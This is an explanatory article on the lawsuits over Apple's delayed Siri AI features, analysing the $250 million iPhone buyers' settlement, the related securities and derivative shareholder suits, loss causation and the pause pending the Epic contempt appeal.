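The settlement offers the same payment to buyers whose claims may have differed in strength. Suppose Nyrek Mason, who bought a phone during the Bella Ramsey campaign, and Devon Simmons, who bought one before it, each lost $61. If Mason had a 30% chance of winning and Simmons had a 10% chance, Mason's claim would be worth about $18 and Simmons's about $6. A buyer in late March 2025 might have had an even weaker claim.

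The second reason is a little unfair to the five plaintiffs. Accardi's complaint dates from May 2025, before anyone had proposed adding iPhone 15 Pro buyers or going back to June 2024. The lead lawyers formally made both changes on 1 May 2026, less than three weeks before the opposition. The five could still have complained earlier about differences among iPhone 16 buyers.

The strongest reason for refusing subclasses, which the order does not mention, is that most claimants would gain little from them. Suppose one claimed phone in five was bought in a period with weaker claims, and those buyers received half as much as everyone else. If the average payment was $61, buyers with stronger claims would get about $68, a gain of $7, and the others about $34. The class would also have to pay more lawyers, wait longer and argue about where to draw the line. A simpler option would be to keep one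 class and pay less for some purchase dates, but that would still require deciding how much weaker those claims are.

The Supreme Court has required separate representation where the conflict is more serious. The settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) covered people already ill from asbestos and people who had been exposed but were still healthy. Those who were ill wanted large payments at once, while those who were healthy needed the money to last for decades. A $34 difference between iPhone buyers is minor by comparison, so Judge Wise probably reached the right result, though the date of purchase deserved more attention.

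The July decision was preliminary. Rule 23(e) requires the judge to consider again at the final hearing whether the deal treats class members fairly relative to one another, and the five plaintiffs can raise the issue again in a formal objection.

### Small payments and weak deterrence

Much of the public criticism concerns questions the judge won't decide. Tsai wrote that $25 was not much consolation for someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone because of features that never shipped. He admitted he didn't know what a better remedy would be. A longer return period wouldn't help much, because most people no longer have their old phone to go back to.

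The software developer Manton Reece replied that class actions against technology companies are now rarely about the customers and mostly about lawyers "skimming some of the money". That misrepresents where the money goes, since claimants should receive far more in total than the lawyers. But his complaint is easier to understand given that a single buyer gets perhaps $61 while a handful of firms share tens of millions.

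Brian Danitz, one of the lead lawyers, defended the deal as "one of the largest in a false advertising case" in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's announcement. The total is large in large part because the settlement covers so many phones, and it comes to less than $7 per phone. A better defense is that almost no buyer would have sued alone, so most would have received nothing without a class action. Lake reports from the lawyers' November filing that buyers who claim should also receive close to the average loss estimated by the plaintiffs' experts.

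The complaint that the settlement is too small to deter misconduct is harder to answer. One of Tsai's readers wrote that "a fine is just a fee to break the law", and another wanted settlements to exceed the profit from the misconduct. Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so $250 million is about 20 hours of profit.

Apple's total profit is a poor measure of what the advertising was worth. If Apple makes about $400 on each extra iPhone, the settlement cancels out the profit on 625,000 phones, or about 1.7% of the iPhones covered by the case. A campaign that persuaded more people than that to buy would still have been profitable. Nobody outside Apple knows how many people it persuaded, and some of them would have bought an iPhone anyway if Apple had honestly advertised the features as coming later.

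A company that expects to pay only 11% of the harm it causes has a weak financial reason to be careful. If the buyers' experts overestimated the harm, the true share is higher. Apple also lost the use of an expensive commercial and suffered months of bad publicity, which may have hurt it more than the payment. A similar payment per phone could deter a smaller company.

Under Rule 23(e), Judge Wise must decide whether the settlement is fair to the class. The rule doesn't separately require the settlement to change Apple's behavior. The judge could reject the amount as too low for the buyers, but not simply because Apple can afford it, since a settlement is not a fine.

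Federal law required Apple to notify state and federal officials of the proposed settlement within ten days of the lawyers' filing, so attorneys general could still object. Judge Wise will also consider how class members have responded, but a small number of complaints would be only weak evidence that they are satisfied. In a $14.8 million settlement over Apple's iCloud storage in 2022, only 20 of almost 17 million class members opted out. Most of the others probably gave it little thought because each had so little money at stake.

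## The shareholder suits and other proceedings over the same delay

The consumer settlement covers only people who bought phones. Its release does not affect two pending investor lawsuits over the delay, and the class never included buyers outside the United States.

Some early reports confused the consumer case with the shareholder suits. The abstract of *Apple Settles Lawsuit Over Late Siri AI Features For $250 Million* (Nellis, 2026) calls the settled case a shareholder lawsuit filed in 2024. MacTech reported the $250 million payment and then described a shareholder's complaint as if both belonged to one case. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* pointed out the mix-up, though it also got the filing year wrong. Peter Landsheft sued in March 2025 as a phone buyer, and nobody will receive any of the $250 million for owning Apple shares.

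| | *Landsheft* | Securities class action | Derivative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | iPhone buyers | People who bought Apple shares | Shareholders, on Apple's behalf |
| Who they accuse | Apple | Apple and five current or former executives | Apple's executives and directors |
| The loss they claim | Overpaying for a phone | A fall in the share price | Harm to Apple itself |
| Who would get the money | Buyers who file claims | Investors who bought at inflated prices | Apple |

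### From Eric Tucker to a Korean pension fund

Apple shareholder Eric Tucker filed the first investor suit on 20 June 2025 against Apple, Tim Cook and two finance chiefs, Luca Maestri and Kevan Parekh. According to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by Shareholder Over Delayed Siri Features Allegedly Lowering Stock Price* (2025), Tucker alleged that Apple had no working prototype of the new Siri when it presented the features in June 2024.

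Five weeks later, a pension fund for police officers in Coral Springs, Florida, filed *City of Coral Springs Police Officers Pension Plan v. Apple*. Its law firm, BLB&G (2025), described the case as related to Tucker's. But the fund also accused Apple of falsely telling investors that it was complying with a 2021 court order, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025) reported. The judge had ordered Apple to let apps send customers to outside payment options, in a case brought by the game company Epic Games. Apple responded with a 27% commission on many of those outside purchases, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt.

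In securities class actions, the judge chooses a lead plaintiff, normally the investor with the largest financial stake. In this case, it is South Korea's National Pension Service, which manages more than $900 billion. Its lawyers set out the current claims in Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed on 28 January. They want to represent everyone who lost money on Apple shares bought between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025. They also added as defendants Craig Federighi and Kelsey Peterson, who had presented the new Siri in the keynote. Judge Wise is handling this case as well as *Landsheft*.

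### What Apple allegedly told investors

The pension fund's lawyers list allegedly false statements about Siri made on nine dates, from the June 2024 keynote to an earnings call on 30 January 2025. Several also appear in the consumer case, including the Bella Ramsey commercial and the words "Available now". Others were aimed at investors, who wanted to know whether AI would persuade people to replace their phones. Apple's executives called the new features a "compelling reason" to upgrade, and the lawyers say Cook expected Siri to be a "killer feature" of the iPhone 16.

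Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check allege that the new Siri gave inaccurate answers to nearly a third of requests in Apple's internal tests, and that Federighi told colleagues it wasn't working properly when he tried it. This would be damaging evidence if it came from the fall of 2024, but the firm's summary doesn't date the tests or his remark. Both allegations also fit badly with the firm's claim, in the same paragraph, that the technology "simply did not exist", because they describe an assistant that existed but was nowhere near ready to sell.

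The lawyers overstate some of their other evidence too. In one heading, they write that the National Advertising Division's inquiry "confirms" that Apple had no functional model of the advertised features, but the Division ruled only on whether Apple had wrongly advertised them as available. They also write that half of the iPhone owners who hadn't upgraded gave the delayed rollout as their "primary reason", but the consumer lawyers, citing what appears to be the same Morgan Stanley survey, said only that the delay had affected those people's decisions.

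### Why investors have to prove intent

A phone buyer could win under California's consumer laws even if Apple sincerely believed its advertisements. Investors can't, because they are suing under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers fraud. They must show that Apple's executives knew their statements were misleading or were deliberately reckless about it. (A second claim, under Section 20(a), would hold Cook, Maestri and Parekh responsible as the people in control of the company.)

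Investors must also present detailed evidence of intent before they see the company's files. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court told judges to let a case continue only if the guilty explanation is at least as convincing as any innocent one.

Apple, like Federighi, says it expected to finish on time. It told the court there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the Siri features would take longer than planned, according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026).

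The argument is strongest for the keynote and weakens with each later statement. The earnings call on 30 January 2025 came only five weeks before Apple announced the delay, and by then its managers may well have seen enough test results to doubt the schedule. But a case built on that call would help only people who bought shares in those five weeks, a small part of the proposed class.

Federal law also protects a company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. "Siri will be able to" is a forecast, while "Available now" is a statement about the present and gets no such protection.

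Investors can prove reliance more easily because they don't each have to remember an advertisement. Courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects all important public information, true or false, so anyone who paid that price relied on the information indirectly.

This presumption also helps Apple. If the share price reflected the "Available now" banner, it presumably also reflected Apple's press release of 9 September 2024, which listed the main Siri abilities among the features coming later. Analysts who cover Apple would have seen that release, even though a shopper might easily have missed it. The investors' better argument is that the release gave them a timetable Apple had no good reason to believe.

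### Connecting the delay to a fall in the share price

The phone buyers say they lost money as soon as they overpaid. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected that argument for investors, because someone who buys a share at an inflated price can also sell it at one. An investor who bought Apple shares in October 2024 and sold them in February 2025, before any of the alleged truth came out, lost nothing to the alleged fraud. Investors therefore have to show that the price fell because the truth came out, a requirement called loss causation.

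The table lists the falls claimed in the pension fund's complaint, along with other events that could explain them.

| Dates in 2025 | What the investors say came out | Claimed fall | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Testimony about App Store commissions | 2.7% | This had nothing to do with Siri |
| 7 to 10 March | Apple's announcement of the Siri delay | 4.8% | The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 4% on 10 March |
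| 12 to 13 March | Morgan Stanley's report that the delay was hurting upgrades | 5.1% | The Nasdaq fell about 2% on 13 March |
| 3 April | A Wall Street Journal article accusing Apple of overhyping its AI | 9.2% | President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the evening before |
| 30 April to 5 May | The contempt ruling, and Cook's remark that Siri needed more time | 6.4% | Apple warned of about $900 million in tariff costs |

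The claim for 3 April is very weak. Apple makes most of its iPhones in Asia, so the tariffs threatened its profits directly, and the whole US stock market fell sharply that day. A critical newspaper article about a delay that Apple had announced four weeks earlier can't have caused much of the 9.2% fall. The last fall is also hard to use, because the investors would have to separate the effect of Cook's remark from that of the contempt ruling.

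The March announcement is the best of the Siri dates because it gave investors specific bad news. Even so, most of the 4.8% drop in Apple's shares matched a fall in the wider market. Subtracting that fall leaves a crude estimate of 0.8 percentage points, which is still roughly $29 billion because Apple was worth about $3.6 trillion. An expert would refine this estimate by working out how Apple's shares usually move with the market.

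Apple made the same general objection when it asked Judge Wise to dismiss the case in February 2026. It accused the pension fund of "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for temporary price drops, according to The Star's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). A later recovery in the share price doesn't defeat a securities claim, but it can reduce the damages, because federal law limits them based on the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out.

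The Star put the shareholders' potential losses at hundreds of billions of dollars. Apple is very unlikely to pay anywhere near that much. The earlier investor case followed a one-day fall of about $74 billion in Apple's market value, and Apple settled it for $490 million, less than 1% of the drop. Still, a settlement of similar size here would cost Apple about twice as much as *Landsheft*.

### A pause that has nothing to do with Siri

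Both sides have finished their written arguments on Apple's motion to dismiss, according to *Apple, Inc*, the case page of the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. But Judge Wise paused the investor case at Apple's request on 17 July 2026, the same day she gave *Landsheft* preliminary approval. 9to5Mac's *Apple cites paused securities fraud case in bid to halt Epic proceedings* reports that the pause will last until the Supreme Court decides whether Apple was properly held in contempt in the Epic case.

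The Supreme Court had agreed on 30 June to hear that appeal (Esfandiari, 2026, *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling*). Apple argues that a court can't punish it for charging a commission that the 2021 order didn't explicitly forbid. If Apple wins, the investors will find it harder to argue that it lied about complying with the order, but the ruling won't affect their claims about Siri.

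Outside parties were still filing arguments in late November 2026. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Spotify were also supporting Epic. The court usually finishes its year's decisions by early July, so the pause could last until the summer of 2027. Judge Wise would then still have to rule on the motion to dismiss. The Siri claims are waiting on the app payments dispute because the investors combined the two accusations.

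### Suing on Apple's behalf

The other shareholder case is *In re Apple Inc. AI Derivative Litigation*. In a derivative case, a shareholder sues a company's managers for harming the company, usually because the board is unlikely to sue its own members. The shareholder must normally ask the board to act first or explain why asking would be pointless.

Steven Hill filed a derivative complaint over the Siri delay on 26 June 2025, six days after Tucker's suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Cook, Others, Over Siri AI Upgrade Delay* (2025), Hill accused Cook, Parekh, Maestri and seven directors of overstating how soon Apple could deliver the features.

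Any money would go to Apple and would come from the executives and directors or, more likely, their insurers. Shareholders would benefit only through the value of their shares. Apple has more than 14 billion shares, so even a $250 million recovery would be worth less than two cents a share. Derivative cases often end with changes to how a board supervises the company. Such changes might do more than a payment to stop Apple from advertising unfinished features again.

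A newer derivative suit has a similar name and many of the same defendants but is about AI training data. In Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), shareholder Phil Rosen accuses Apple's leaders of letting the company train AI on pirated books and people's voices without permission.

### What the settlement can and can't prove

Apple denied liability in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, but the main obstacle for shareholders who want to use the deal against it is Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule bars anyone, including people who didn't sign the agreement, from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Companies often settle to avoid cost and risk, and fewer would do so if settlements could be used to prove fault in later lawsuits.

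Unlike the settlement, a jury verdict that Apple's advertisements were misleading would have allowed the shareholders to ask Judge Wise to treat that point as already decided. They would still have had to prove intent and loss causation.

Rule 408 allows settlements as evidence for other purposes. In the derivative case, shareholders might use the $250 million to show how much the delay cost Apple, as long as they proved separately that its leaders were at fault.

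The rule also doesn't protect the underlying facts. The investors could ask Apple for the same test results, schedules and internal messages that the consumer lawyers have already seen. The most useful files would be test results dated between June 2024 and January 2025, and any warnings that reached the people preparing Apple's earnings calls. The investors could also question Federighi and Peterson under oath.

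The investors probably have to defeat Apple's motion to dismiss before they can get its documents. Federal law generally blocks the exchange of evidence in a securities case while such a motion is pending, and Judge Wise's pause adds to the wait. The consumer lawyers got Apple's documents without ever winning a ruling.

Apple seems likely to be more willing to settle with investors because of what its internal messages might reveal, although The Next Web argues that it will be less willing. If the messages are damaging, Apple will have a strong reason to settle before anyone reads them aloud in court, and the public may never learn what its managers knew.

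### Buyers outside the United States

The settlement doesn't stop people in other countries from suing Apple or complaining to a regulator under their own laws. In May 2026, The Next Web said EU consumer authorities might take up the issue, but it didn't report that any had. Apple's defense that it eventually delivered the features for free would be weaker there, because Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones in the EU when it launched in September 2026.
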